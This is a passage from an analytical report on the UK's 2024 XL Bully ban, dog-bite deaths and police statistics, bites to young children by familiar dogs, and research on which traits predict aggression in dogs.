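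The police also find it hard to tell whether a dog belongs to a banned type. According to Kent Police, officers assessed 193 dogs in kennels in 2025 and decided that 81 of them, or 42%, did not. These dogs had already seemed suspicious enough to seize, so the error rate among dogs in the street could be much higher or lower.

### Certificates, seizures and kennel bills

The ban came in two steps. From 31 December 2023 it was illegal to breed, sell or give away an XL Bully, or to take one out without a lead and muzzle. From 1 February 2024 it was illegal to own one without a certificate, which owners had to apply for by 31 January. They had to neuter and microchip the dog, insure it against injuring other people, keep it where it could not escape, and have someone aged 16 or over hold its lead in public. The government paid compensation for 406 dogs whose owners chose to have them put down.

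Defra had expected about 10,000 XL Bullies, but owners registered more than 57,000. Some of those dogs are probably not XL Bullies, because owners of borderline dogs risked losing them if they didn't register. Expert assessors quoted in the BBC's *100 dogs a month destroyed since XL bully ban* said that up to a third of the registered dogs might be other types. Even if a third were, Defra's estimate would have been less than a third of the true number.

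The ban has removed few of these dogs so far. Defra's *XL Bully dogs* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, reports 55,837 living dogs with certificates on 22 January 2026, about 2% fewer than owners had registered. The drop may be small partly because some owners don't report deaths, but the dogs are also young. Defra accepted 6,813 confirmations of neutering for dogs that were under a year old when the ban took effect, about one in eight of those registered. Many of these young dogs should live into the 2030s.

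Police enforced the ban mainly against dogs without certificates. Forces in England and Wales seized 4,586 suspected banned dogs between February and September 2024, according to Police Professional's *More than 4,500 XL Bully dogs seized by police since ban*. Nineteen forces told the BBC that in the first eight months of 2024 they seized 1,991 suspected banned dogs, compared with 283 in all of 2023, and destroyed 818 dogs.

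A seized dog often waits months in kennels for an expert or a court, and its owner cannot visit it. Annual kennel and veterinary bills for the police rose from £4 million to £25 million, and Defra gave £9.5 million towards them. The RSPCA received 609 reports of XL Bullies being neglected or treated cruelly in 2023, 1,235 in 2024 and 849 in 2025 (Webb, 2026, *XL bullies 'demonised', despite incident report drop*).

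### Deaths by year

| Year | UK deaths in press, police and court reports | Deaths that reports link to an XL Bully or cross |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 | 5 |
| 2023 | 9 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026 so far | 4 | 0 |

The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a safety charity, found that six people died from dog bites in 2022 and 20 in 2023, according to Newswav. Westgarth and Tulloch, however, give ten deaths for 2022.

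The figures probably differ because they assign deaths to different years. The charity appears to use data from the Office for National Statistics, which counts deaths in England and Wales by year of registration. A death from a dog attack is usually registered only after a coroner's inquest, which can take many months, so the 2023 total would include people who died in 2022. Deaths probably jumped in 2022, from a long-run average of about three a year, and then stayed high. The apparent tripling in 2023 is mostly due to the delay in registration.

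Over the two years, the official total is 26 deaths and the press total is 20. Some of the six extra deaths in the official total may have occurred in 2021. As in America, the official category also includes people whom a dog knocked over, and the press may miss such deaths. The press totals for 2022 also differ by one. The 11 deaths in the table include an 89-year-old man who died of a blood infection after a terrier bit his finger, whom Westgarth and Tulloch may have left out.

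### How dangerous the type was

Because owners had to register their dogs, Britain has a better estimate of its number of XL Bullies than America has ever had for pit bulls. The 57,000 registered dogs are about 0.4% of the UK's dogs, using the 13 million that the BBC gives as the best estimate. XL Bullies were involved in 11 of the 24 deaths from 2021 to 2023, or 46%. On those figures, an XL Bully was about 190 times as likely as another dog to be involved in a death.

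That ratio is probably too high, because some owners never registered and some labels came from witnesses or reporters after the attack. But even if there were five times as many XL Bullies as owners registered, and half of the labels were wrong, the ratio would still be about 13. Westgarth and Tulloch fairly pointed out in 2023 that nobody had studied how often XL Bullies bite, but the government was right that the type was involved in a far larger share of deaths than its share of the dog population.

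The ratio does not separate the effect of the breed from the effect of its owners. Westgarth and Tulloch point out that powerful breeds have long been linked to deprived areas, where injuries of all kinds are more common, and that a minority of owners want such dogs for status or crime. Careless breeding during the pandemic could also have produced many nervous or badly reared dogs. If the same people had bought Rottweilers instead, some of these deaths might still have happened.

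XL Bullies killed about 3.6 people a year before the ban, so replacing about 16,000 of them with ordinary dogs would prevent one death a year. That number needed to ban is far lower than the 530,000 for American pit bull types at nine times the ordinary risk. If the ban had prevented all 3.6 deaths a year, the police kennel and vet bill would have come to about £7 million per death prevented, though the ban would also have prevented many serious injuries.

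### Deaths since the ban

XL Bullies kept killing people after the ban. Two of them killed Esther Martin at a house in Essex on 3 February 2024, two days after certificates became compulsory. Reports link the type to nine deaths in the 33 months from February 2024 to October 2026, or 3.3 a year, compared with 11 in the 37 months before the ban, or 3.6 a year. A difference that small could easily be chance.

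The more recent figures are better, with three such deaths in 2025 and none so far in 2026. At the old rate there would have been six or seven over those 22 months, and at that rate chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in nine. The evidence of improvement is weaker than that suggests, because the period starts after the bad year of 2024, and a list of rare events usually contains a good run somewhere.

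The ban could be saving lives even if the death rate is flat, because the number of XL Bullies had been rising quickly and would probably be much higher by now without a ban on breeding. To know how many lives the ban saved, researchers would have to estimate how fast the population would have grown without it, and nobody has reliable counts from before 2024.

In two of the nine deaths, the dog was reportedly certified. One killed a ten-year-old girl in Yorkshire in 2024 and the other a nine-month-old boy in Wales in 2025. Two deaths among roughly 56,000 certified dogs in 33 months is about 13 per million dog-years. All other dogs, apart from XL Bullies, killed eight people in that time, or about 0.2 per million dog-years. With only two deaths, the true rate for certified dogs could be from 7 to 200 times the rate for other dogs. The deaths did not influence the breed label, because the owners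 had already registered these dogs as XL Bullies.

The rate for certified dogs is also about a fifth of the rate for XL Bullies before the ban. Muzzles, neutering and secure fences may have helped, but it is at least as likely that careful owners were more willing to register. Some reports may also have left out that a dog had a certificate.

Muzzles and leads are compulsory only in public, and at least five of the nine deaths happened in a home. Kleine Zeitung's *XL-Bully biss in England Mann zu Tode* describes how a 46 kg dog killed an 84-year-old man as he walked home from a pub in Warrington in 2025. The dog was uncertified, so the law already forbade its owner to keep it. Only a gate with a bolt had held it in. A court jailed the owner for 12 years.

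### Attacks that the police record

The police record an offence when a dog that is dangerously out of control injures a person or an assistance dog. Reporters get the totals by sending freedom of information requests to each force, so the totals depend on which forces reply.

A BBC count covering 37 of the 43 police forces found nearly 22,000 dog attacks in 2022, according to Pet Business World. BBC's *Police record 21% rise in dog attacks in England and Wales* later gave 25,291 for the same year and 30,539 for 2023. The best-known figure for 2024 is 31,920, up 2% on 2023, with three forces missing. BBC's *Dog attacks up nationwide over past five years* gives 32,568, up 4%, but also has gaps. The two totals for 2024 differ by about 650 attacks, roughly as much as the 2% rise.

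The newest figure comes from the *Daily Mirror* and is not comparable with these. In *Britain's dog attack crisis*, Elliott reports that the newspaper found 16,040 offences in 2020 and 29,400 in 2025, an increase of 83%. The 2025 figure is 8% below the BBC's 31,920, but this may not mean that attacks fell that year, because the *Mirror* may have heard from a different set of forces.

The ban could hardly have changed these totals. Even if an XL Bully were ten times as likely as another dog to injure someone, 57,000 of them would cause about 4% of recorded attacks. Preventing half of those would lower the total by 2%, less than the difference between many of these counts. In the West Midlands, police recorded 1,178 offences in the first ten months of 2023 and 1,105 in the same months of 2024, a 6% fall that could be due to chance.

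### What each claim would need

Recorded dog attacks rose by between 2% and 4% in 2024, after rising 21% in 2023. Mark Hobrough, the chief constable who leads on dangerous dogs for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said in early 2025 that the ban had "undoubtedly" driven down the number of attacks, but this can be true only if they would otherwise have risen more. The police had partly explained the 2023 jump by better reporting and by dogs that had met too few people during lockdown, and those effects could have faded without a ban.

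The continued rise in attacks after the ban, which opponents often cite, would be evidence of failure only if XL Bullies had caused enough attacks for their removal to noticeably affect the total. The total also doesn't measure whether the remaining attacks are less severe. Hospital admissions rose by 11% in 2023–24, but only two months of that year came after the ban on unregistered dogs, so they don't help assess the ban either.

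The most relevant claim that the ban has worked concerns the severity of injuries. Vivien Lees, a plastic surgeon in Manchester, told the BBC in 2025 that she still saw serious injuries but that "some of the worst ones have been less common". She remembered a similar fall after the 1991 Act. A ban on powerful dogs should have this effect, but this is one surgeon's impression, and her hospital may have received fewer of the worst cases. Records of reconstructive surgery from many hospitals, over several years before and after the ban, would test her impression.

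Nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of the ban. Scotland and Northern Ireland introduced similar rules later than England and Wales, which could allow a comparison, but Northern Ireland has so few people that one would expect an XL Bully to kill someone there only about once a decade. A better design would compare police areas within England and Wales. Defra has released the locations of certified dogs, so researchers could check whether severe injuries fell further in areas with many XL Bullies per person than in areas with few. They would need several years of injury data recorded the same way everywhere.

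Such data do not exist, because the law does not require anyone to report a dog bite. The Animal Sentience Committee, which advises ministers on how policy affects animals, called this an "evidence void". It backed inquest-style investigations of bites, consistent use of the Dunbar scale, and routine measurements, photographs and DNA samples from the dogs. Without these measures, even a large reduction in severe bites could go unnoticed.

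### The changes of 2026

Defra answered the committee in March 2026. It admitted that the evidence for the ban was limited and that the number of dogs had exceeded its estimates, but it defended the decision, citing the rise in attacks and XL Bullies' disproportionate part in them. It said that muzzling struck a balance between letting the dogs exercise and protecting the public.

In a BBC *Panorama* programme on 30 March, the RSPCA and the family of a young woman killed by an XL Bully criticised the law. *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny* (Webb, 2026) reports that the government then conceded it needed to do more. The next day a court gave a ten-year prison sentence to one of the owners of the dogs that killed Esther Martin.

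The Dog Control Coalition, whose members include the RSPCA, Dogs Trust, the Kennel Club and the British Veterinary Association, wants the government to replace breed bans with prevention. It argues that any dog can be a risk if people breed it irresponsibly and socialise it poorly. That is true, but the deaths suggest that some types are more dangerous than others. The coalition also favours dog licences, which would pay for more wardens and for teaching owners. Britain had a dog licence from 1878 until 1987, when the government scrapped it in most of the country because few owners complied and it cost too much to run. The evidence for the coalition's proposals is no better than the evidence for the ban.

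Dogs killed three people in one week in April 2026. Two dogs killed a three-month-old girl near Redcar on 9 April, a family's lurcher killed a 19-year-old woman in Essex the next day, and two dogs killed a 78-year-old woman in Wolverhampton on 15 April. None of the dogs was reported to be an XL Bully. Neighbours said the Redcar dogs were Pocket Bullies, smaller relatives that the official definition excludes. If so, the case illustrates the problem with banning by height, though one death does not show whether owners are switching to smaller Bullies.

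The government changed the conditions for certified dogs in June. Compulsory insurance ended on 1 July because Dogs Trust, the only provider, had decided to stop offering it, according to Blue Cross' *XL bully ban explained*. Owners are still liable for any injury their dogs cause, but an uninsured owner may be unable to pay the victim.

The other change, from 1 November, bars owners from leaving a child under 12 close to a banned dog in a home or other private place unless an adult is supervising, according to Defra's *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds*. This is the first condition aimed at the inside of the home, where both known deaths involving certified dogs took place. Both victims were under 12. The police will seldom learn of a breach until a child is hurt, so the rule will have to work mainly by changing what owners do. The RSPCA agrees with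 the rule's purpose but objects that it covers only banned types, which the charity believes encourages parents to think other dogs are safe, according to GB News' *Children under 12 to be banned from being left alone*.

The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), from the Conservative MP Christopher Chope, would make ministers consult the public and publish three years of comparative data on deaths before banning another type of dog. It would not require data on non-fatal injuries, where a ban's effect would be easier to measure.

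In October, Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, argued in a paper that the law should target irresponsible ownership, poor training and poor socialisation instead of a dog's breed or appearance (Mansfield, 2026, *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*). She may be right about why dogs attack, but the case for this ban rests mainly on how often the attacks are fatal.

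## Young children bitten by dogs they know

Small children get most of their bites from ordinary pets they already know, but the new British rule on supervising children under 12 covers only banned types of dog. *Epidemiology and outcomes of pediatric dog bites* (Nakasian, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 711 visits to a children's emergency department in Ohio in 2023 and 2024. The family's own dog caused 41% of the bites, and a neighbour's, relative's or friend's dog caused another 46%. Strays and dogs with unfamiliar owners accounted for only 10%. In the Cheshire survey, whose respondents were mostly adults, more than half of the victims had never met the dog.

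A family dog causes more bites than a stray because it meets the child far more often. It may see the child dozens of times a day, and a stray only a few times a year. The family dog is almost certainly much less likely to bite at any one meeting, so the 41% does not mean that it is more dangerous than a stray.

### Children's bite rates

In the 1994 American telephone survey, 6.4 of every 1,000 children and 2 of every 1,000 adults had a bite that needed medical attention in the past year, although both rates are based on few bites. The gap was much smaller for bites of all kinds, at 24.5 per 1,000 children and about 16 per 1,000 adults. Roughly a quarter of the children's bites needed treatment, compared with an eighth of the adults'. Parents are probably quicker to take a child to a doctor than to go themselves, but small children are also more often bitten on the face.

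Children's overall bite rate had fallen by 47%, to about 13 per 1,000, when the CDC repeated the survey in 2001–2003, according to Gilchrist and colleagues. This was below the adult rate, which had hardly changed. The fall was steepest among boys and among children under five, but the survey included no questions that would explain it. Bitten children were still more likely than bitten adults to need medical attention.

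Tulloch, Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues (2021), in *English hospital episode data analysis (1998–2018)*, found that the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites among children under 15 stayed between 12.9 and 15.8 per 100,000 a year, with no trend, while the adult rate rose from 4.8 to 15.0. Children were 2.7 times as likely as adults to be admitted in 1998, but about equally likely by 2018. The researchers suggest that prevention programmes, which mostly target children, may have kept the children's rate steady despite a general rise, but they had no data to test this.

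One study's statistical model puts the peak risk at ages five to nine, but it compares admissions for dog injuries with admissions for everything else, and toddlers are admitted for other reasons more often than older children. Dividing the dog-injury admissions by the number of years in each age band gives an earlier peak.

| Age | Admissions, 1998–2018 | Admissions per year, for each single year of age |
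|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 595 | 28 |
| 1–4 | 10,828 | 129 |
| 5–9 | 9,807 | 93 |
| 10–14 | 7,421 | 71 |

Of the 595 babies, 466 were at least six months old, the age at which many begin to crawl. Very young babies can still die in a dog attack, as the American deaths show, but most injuries happen once the child can reach the dog.

Among the English records that include a setting, 91% of the children's injuries happened in a home. More than half of the records include no setting, and the code for "home" does not show whose home or whose dog it was.

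### From a hug to a bite

A bite to a small child usually begins with the child approaching a dog that is lying still. In *Caregiver Reports of Interactions between Children up to 6 Years*, Arhant, Beetz and Troxler (2017) surveyed 402 people, mostly Austrian and German mothers, who lived with a young child and a dog. Three-quarters often saw the child pet the dog's body, 46% hug it, and 21% lie down beside it while it rested. Only 7% often saw the child wake the dog, though a resting dog may feel much the same when a child lies down beside it.

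Many dogs dislike being hugged, and they usually show it before they bite. *Teaching Children and Parents to Understand Dog Signaling* (Meints, Brelsford and De Keuster, 2018) describes a "ladder" of distress signals. On the lower steps, the dog blinks, yawns, licks its nose or turns its head away. If the child carries on, the dog may walk off, or crouch with its tail tucked under. On the top steps, it stiffens, stares, growls, snaps and finally bites. Dogs do not always climb the ladder in order, and a dog that has learned that turning away does not stop the hugging may snap much sooner.

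Small children miss most signs of stress in dogs. They look mainly at the dog's face, and when three- to five-year-olds watched clips of stressed dogs, they mistook most of the signals for playfulness or affection, according to *Can Children of Different Ages Recognize Dog Communication Signals in Different Situations?* Bared teeth can look like a smile to them. Adults are better at recognizing growls and snaps but often overlook quieter signals, and may think a dog that has frozen in a child's arms is enjoying itself.

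A young child's small height makes a bite worse, and a child who hugs a dog puts their face next to its mouth. *Behavioural characteristics associated with dog bites to children*, a study of 203 children with bites at a Philadelphia hospital, found that 70% of the bites to children under seven were to the face, while 72% of those to older children were to the arms or legs. In Ohio, children with wounds to the face, head or neck were 6.4 years old on average, and the hospital admitted 17% of them, compared with 9.7 years and 6.5% for children with wounds only elsewhere.

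In the 1980s, researchers watched two- to five-year-olds with their family dogs. The dogs retreated from about 18% of hugs and kisses and 10% of petting, according to Arhant, Beetz and Troxler. *Dog Bite Risk* adds, apparently from the same study, that when children pulled a dog's tail, hair or paws, the dog bit or tried to bite nearly a third of the time.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with what parents report. In the Austrian and German survey, 15% of caregivers often saw the child pull at the dog, yet only 11 of 326 said the dog had ever bitten the child, and none of those bites needed treatment. Most of the "attempts" were probably snaps or mouthing that left no mark. The children were 2.5 years old on average, so 11 bites is about 13 per 1,000 children a year, the same as the American rate for 2001–2003. The match is partly coincidence, because the caregivers were volunteers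 and each reported on only one dog.

### The dogs behind the bites

Owners who take a dog to a specialist after it bites a child can give a history that hospital notes lack. In *Behavioral assessment of child-directed canine aggression*, Reisner, Shofer and Nance (2007) reviewed the records of 103 dogs that vets referred to a University of Pennsylvania clinic between 2002 and 2005. The dogs had bitten 111 children whose age and circumstances were recorded, 34 of them under six.

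Among the children under six, 44% of the bites happened while the dog was guarding food or another possession. Another 18% followed something that may have hurt the dog, such as the child stepping or falling on it, but none of the bites to older children happened this way. Dogs most often bit older children while guarding territory (23%). Across all ages, 18% of the bites followed friendly contact, such as petting or hugging, by a child the dog knew.

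These shares depend on how often each situation occurs as well as how dangerous it is. Most parents in the Austrian and German survey (76%) had never seen their child interfere with the dog's food, while most saw their child pet the dog all the time. If guarding still produces more bites than petting, interfering with a dog's food must be far more likely to provoke a bite. Petting leads to many bites mainly because children do it so often.

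In the Philadelphia hospital study, by contrast, most bites to younger children followed friendly contact that the child had started indoors with a familiar dog. Differences between the two samples could explain this. The clinic saw dogs whose owners had sought help for aggression, often after several bites, which favours recurring habits such as guarding. The hospital saw wounds bad enough to bring a child in, which favours bites to the face and therefore bites that follow hugs. In the 441 Ohio cases where the notes described what the child had been doing, 12% of bites involved the dog's food, toy or treat, 8% followed petting or hugging and 7% followed disturbing a sleeping dog. Staff recorded 23% as unprovoked, but often no adult had been watching and the child was too young to explain.

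The clinic's records also show that 79 of 98 dogs had bitten someone before. The study's best-known result, that two-thirds of the dogs with a known history had never bitten a child before, can make the bites seem more unexpected than they were. Many owners had evidence that their dog would bite but had not applied it to children.

Reisner and colleagues found signs of anxiety in 77% of the dogs, such as fear of thunderstorms or distress when left alone. Vets identified or suspected a medical problem in half of all the dogs, most often in the joints, bones or skin. A dog with a sore hip may put up with an adult stroking its head but bite a toddler who leans on its back. The study had no comparison group of dogs that did not bite, so it could not show whether these problems were more common than usual.

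The same gap limits what the study shows about neutering and training. Of the dogs that bit, 93% were neutered and 66% had been to obedience classes, so neither guarantees that a dog won't bite. Both may still help, because some owners may have tried them only after the dog became aggressive.

### Why "never leave them alone" often fails

Parents know the standard advice never to leave a small child alone with a dog, but many do not follow it. About half of the caregivers in the Austrian and German survey left the two unsupervised, and about half let the child play or cuddle with the dog as much as they liked, according to *Risk to small children from family dog often underestimated* (2016), a university press release. The caregivers rated their own attentiveness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Even careful parents cannot supervise constantly, because they have to cook, answer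 the door and sleep.

Caregivers are even less cautious with the family's own dog because they trust it. In *Attitudes of caregivers to supervision of child-family dog interactions* (Arhant, Landenberger and colleagues, 2016), caregivers looked at five pictures of children with dogs and said whether they would step in. On average, the same caregivers agreed with experts on about four of the pictures if the dog was unfamiliar, but on only about two if it was their own.

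A dog's reputation also affects how much danger parents see. Náhlík, Eretová and colleagues (2022), in *How Parents Perceive the Potential Risk of a Child-Dog Interaction*, showed 207 Czech parents photographs of a six-year-old girl in five situations that often lead to bites, each with three different dogs. Parents saw danger in 65% of the pictures with a pit bull, 63% of those with a small terrier and 49% of those with a Labrador cross, though the girl was doing the same things. They recognised the risk of touching a food bowl 78% of the time, but the risk of hugging, staring or sitting by a toy only about half the time. Dog owners did slightly better than other parents, recognising the risk 59% of the time compared with 53%.

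An adult in the room may not prevent a bite either. In the Philadelphia hospital study, a parent was present for about 80% of the bites that followed petting. Whether supervision helps depends on how often parents are also present when petting doesn't lead to a bite. If they are there for 90% of all petting, a bite is less than half as likely with a parent present as without one, according to the relative-risk formula used for unneutered dogs. If they are there for only 60%, a bite is more than twice as likely with a parent present. No study has measured how often parents are present during petting.

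Attentive supervision seems to change what children do. Caregivers who rated themselves as more attentive reported that children less often disturbed the resting dog, grabbed it or handled it roughly. Inattentive caregivers would miss some of this behaviour, so the real difference may be larger. But attentive caregivers did not report less aggression from the dog, perhaps because so few dogs showed any.

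A baby gate can prevent a bite without an adult having to notice a dog's yawn or turned head, understand it, and reach the child in time. Separate resting and feeding places would have prevented at least four of the survey's 11 bites, all four of which came from disturbing a resting dog. Caregivers used this measure least, at 2.8 on the six-point scale. Lessons for children can't replace separation at the most dangerous ages, because a one-year-old is too young to learn the dog's signals.

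### A good record with adults

Owners mostly judge a dog by its past behaviour, and most of that past was spent with adults. Suppose a dog has lived with a couple for five years and, as in the invented town, has had 20 close encounters with people a day, without ever biting. If those 36,500 encounters were independent, the couple could be 95% confident that the dog bites in fewer than about one in 12,000 encounters of that kind. But the couple never fell on the dog while it slept, pulled themselves up by its ears or crawled towards its bowl. The dog has no record in those situations, and the five years without a bite make the couple less likely to watch for them.

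In the Austrian and German survey, 70% of the dogs had joined the household before the child was born. These dogs approached the child less than dogs that had grown up with children and showed more fear of it (2.1 against 1.6 on the six-point scale), but they were no more aggressive. Fear was highest when the child was between six months and three years old, which fits the English peak in hospital admissions among children aged one to four.

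A dog's record with a child also becomes outdated as the child grows. A dog that tolerated a baby on a blanket must then deal with a toddler who grabs, and later a four-year-old who tries to lift it, groom it or play doctor with it. The caregivers said they became less attentive over the same years.

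## What predicts aggression in a dog

A dog's clean record gives its owner little information about how it will act in situations it has never faced, so other warning signs would be useful. Researchers have looked for them mainly by surveying thousands of owners and checking which traits are more common in aggressive dogs. They have found several, but together these traits explain only a small part of why some dogs threaten people and others do not.

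### The first three months

Puppies learn most easily that people are safe during the socialisation period, from about three to twelve weeks of age. The idea comes mainly from John Paul Scott and John Fuller, who raised puppies of several breeds at a laboratory in Maine and published their results in 1965. Newborn puppies can't see or hear, but from about three weeks they approach almost anything new. Over the following weeks, their fear of strange things grows until it outweighs their curiosity. In experiments at the same laboratory, researchers raised some litters in fenced fields and began handling the puppies at different ages. Puppies that met people during the socialisation period became tame, even if the handling was brief. Those that met nobody until later stayed fearful and were very hard to train.

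Baslington-Davies, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Scientific Evidence Relating to the Effect of Early Experience*, reviewed 14 studies of how a dog's first six months affect its later aggression towards people. They found a marked increase in aggression towards people in general only among livestock-guarding dogs that had grown up in remote areas with very little human contact. Puppy classes made no difference to this kind of aggression. Early contact could therefore be essential and still be a poor predictor among pets, because nearly all of them have had enough of it.

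### What owners report

In 2014, Rachel Casey and colleagues published a British survey based on about 4,000 replies to some 15,000 questionnaires. According to the University of Bristol's *How common is aggression in UK dogs?*, nearly 7% of owners said their dog barked, lunged, growled or bit when people came to the house, about 5% reported this on walks, and 3% reported it towards family members. Most of the aggressive dogs behaved this way in only one of those situations.

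Breed, sex, neutering, training and the owner's age were all linked to aggression in the survey, but together they explained little of the difference between dogs. Dogs with owners under 25 were almost twice as likely to be aggressive as dogs with owners over 40, according to *Aggressive Training Breeds Aggressive Dogs*, an article on the dog trainer's website Positively whose figures appear to come from this survey. The National Canine Research Council's *No single factor explains barking, growling, lunging and biting behavior in dogs* notes that the survey did not report how severe any bite was, so a dog that once barked at a visitor counted as aggressive.

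In *Aggressive behaviour is affected by demographic, environmental and behavioural factors*, Mikkola, Salonen and colleagues (2021) used a stricter definition of aggression in Finland. They compared 1,791 purebred dogs that often growled at people, or at least sometimes tried to snap or bite, with 7,479 that had never done any of these things. An earlier Finnish study that counted a single bark as aggression classed 45% of dogs as aggressive towards strangers or familiar people outside the family, while a later one using the stricter definition classed 6% as aggressive towards strangers.

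Fear was the strongest predictor of aggression in Finland. Highly fearful dogs had 5.2 times the odds of aggression that fearless dogs had. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that highly fearful dogs were 5.2 times as likely to be aggressive. If 10% of fearless dogs were aggressive, their odds would be 1 to 9, and odds 5.2 times as high would mean that about 37% of highly fearful dogs were aggressive.

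The Finnish model used fear, breed, sex, age, size, the owner's experience and whether the dog lived with other dogs. Given a random pair of one aggressive and one non-aggressive dog, it could pick out the aggressive one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had an easier task than an owner or a shelter would, because Mikkola and colleagues left out the dogs in between, such as those that growled only sometimes.

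In *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear*, Julia Espinosa and colleagues collected C-BARQ answers and life histories for 4,497 dogs. Of the ten factors they tested, living with a child was most strongly related to aggression and explained about 3.4% of the variation in scores. Breed group explained 2.7%, weight 1.3%, and bad experiences before six months of age 0.6%.

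### Dogs that bit somebody

Owner surveys mostly measure growling and snapping, but *Which Dogs Bite?* (Gershman, Sacks and Wright, 1994) studied actual bites. It covered 178 Denver dogs whose first bite of someone outside the household was serious enough that the victim got medical treatment. Interviewers matched each of them with a dog from the same area that had never bitten anyone outside its household, which they found by dialling similar telephone numbers.

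| Factor | Finland: odds ratio for frequent aggression | Denver: odds ratio for a first treated bite to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| High fear, compared with none | 5.2 (4.5–5.9) | Not measured |
| Male | 1.7 (1.5–1.9) | 6.2 (2.5–15.1) |
| Unneutered | No improvement to the model | 2.6 (1.1–6.3) |
| Body size | Small dogs 1.5 times the odds of large ones (1.3–1.8) | Dogs over 50 lb (23 kg) 1.5 times the odds of lighter ones (0.7–3.1) |
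| Child in the home | Family size did not improve the model | 3.5 (1.6–7.5) |
| Chained in the yard | Not measured | 2.8 (1.0–8.1) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and both studies adjusted each ratio for the other factors in their models. The Denver intervals are wide because the study was small.

The dogs' behaviour at home was almost no help in predicting which would bite. Owners reported that 26% of the biting dogs and 26% of the others had nipped a member of the household, and that 11% of the biting dogs and 10% of the others had bitten one. More of the biting dogs had growled or snapped at visitors, 51% against 42%, but the difference could be due to chance. This fits the British finding that most dogs are aggressive in only one kind of situation.

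Owners' answers were not always reliable, so some may not have reported earlier bites. Among owners of biting dogs who said they had licensed the dog in the past year, the bite report confirmed a current licence for only 44%.

### Fear, early adversity and where the dog came from

Fear is the most consistent predictor of aggression in dogs. Flint, Coe and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors associated with stranger-directed aggression in domestic dogs*, found a strong link between fear of strangers and aggression towards them. According to *Owner-Directed Canine Aggression in Thailand*, fear triggered aggression in 68 of 80 dogs that had been aggressive to their owners. A frightened dog that makes a person retreat by growling or biting will probably growl or bite again.

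Part of the link between fear and aggression, however, comes from how researchers measure fear. The same owner reports both. Mikkola and colleagues also classed a dog as moderately fearful if it had growled or barked when meeting strangers or strange dogs, so their measure of fear included some of the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

Espinosa and colleagues asked owners about seven kinds of early adversity, including abuse, serious injury, long periods on a chain and separation from a caregiver, and counted only events the owners were sure about. Dogs that had such experiences before six months of age averaged 1.93 for aggression, compared with 1.82 for the rest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a dog with early adversity would score higher than a dog without it only about 55% of the time, though the researchers call the effect substantial.

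The finding that breeds differ in how much adversity affects them is also weak. Three of the 34 breeds tested showed significantly more aggression after early adversity: the American Eskimo dog, the American leopard hound and the Siberian husky. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 34.

Dogs from pet shops seem more likely to be aggressive than dogs from breeders. Baslington-Davies and colleagues report that they were up to 2.4 times as likely to be aggressive towards their owners, and Flint and colleagues found pet-shop dogs among those with the greatest odds of aggression towards strangers. Commercial breeders may handle puppies too little or take them from their mothers too soon, although adding age at weaning did not improve the Finnish model. People who buy on impulse may also be less careful owners. The review found no effect of a dog's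 source on aggression towards people in general.

### Sex, neutering, age, size and pain

Males are more often aggressive in most studies, but the size of the difference depends on the victim. The Denver ratio of 6.2 is for bites to outsiders. Among 227 Canadian dogs that had bitten people they lived with or knew well, 117 were male and 110 female (Spangler, Bate and colleagues, 2001).

The evidence on neutering is conflicting. In Denver, 57% of the biting dogs and 29% of the others were unneutered. But half of the biting dogs had no licence in the past year, compared with 24% of the others, and they were twice as likely to have missed a rabies vaccination. Leaving a dog unneutered may therefore be partly a sign of a careless owner. Flint and colleagues found high odds of aggression towards strangers in neutered males. This could mean that neutering makes some dogs more fearful, or that owners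 neuter dogs that are already aggressive.

Larger surveys do not by themselves settle what predicts aggression. *Aggression toward Familiar People, Strangers, and Conspecifics in Gonadectomized and Intact Dogs* reports data on 15,370 dogs. Before any adjustment, age at neutering was significantly linked to aggression towards familiar people, but so was almost every other factor, because a sample that large makes even trivial differences statistically significant.

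Older dogs were more often aggressive in Finland, but in Denver the biting dogs tended to be younger, with 60% under five compared with 47% of the non-biting dogs. Gershman and colleagues studied first bites in Denver. A dog prone to biting is likely to bite for the first time while young, and owners often get rid of dogs that bite repeatedly. The Finnish owners described pets they had kept, and older dogs are more likely to have painful joints or poor eyesight.

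According to their owners, small dogs growl and snap more than larger dogs. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that owners play with and train small dogs less, and seldom seek help for their aggression because they do not find it frightening. A small dog's bite is less likely to need treatment, which would explain why the Denver study, based on treated bites, did not find small dogs more aggressive.

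Pain is probably an underrated cause of aggression. Flint and colleagues found the highest risk of severe aggression towards strangers in males and in dogs with health problems, which were also common among the Philadelphia clinic's dogs. Most surveys lack the medical records needed to test the connection, and owners may not notice the pain. In *When dogs react*, caregivers who were worse at recognising chronic pain reported more aggressive and reactive behaviour in their dogs.

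### Punishment and chains

Dogs whose owners use harsh training tend to be more aggressive. In *Associations between owner personality and psychological status*, each extra point on a scale of aversive training methods multiplied the odds of aggression towards strangers by 1.5. The owner's consistency seems to matter too. Baslington-Davies and colleagues describe a study in which dogs trained with both punishment and rewards were less aggressive if the owner punished consistently, but had nearly double the risk of aggression if the owner did not.

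Punishment could make a dog aggressive by teaching it to associate hands or strangers with pain and so to fear them. But an owner may also punish a dog because it already growls and gentler methods have failed. *Impacts of Puppy Early Life Experiences, Puppy-Purchasing Practices, and Owner Characteristics* found that British owners whose dogs had shown aggression were more likely to have used aversive methods within 21 months of getting the dog, which fits either explanation.

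In *Risk factors for human-directed aggression in a referral level clinical population*, Lord, Loftus and colleagues compared 200 aggressive dogs at a British behaviour clinic with 200 dogs that had other problems. They found that attending more puppy classes was associated with more aggression. The more likely explanation is that owners of difficult puppies sign up for more classes, though some classes may frighten puppies.

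The Denver study does not support the case against punishment. Of the biting dogs, 3% had owners who had pinned them down or strung them up by the chain, compared with 8% of the other dogs. Only 19 dogs had been treated this way, so the figures are weak evidence in either direction.

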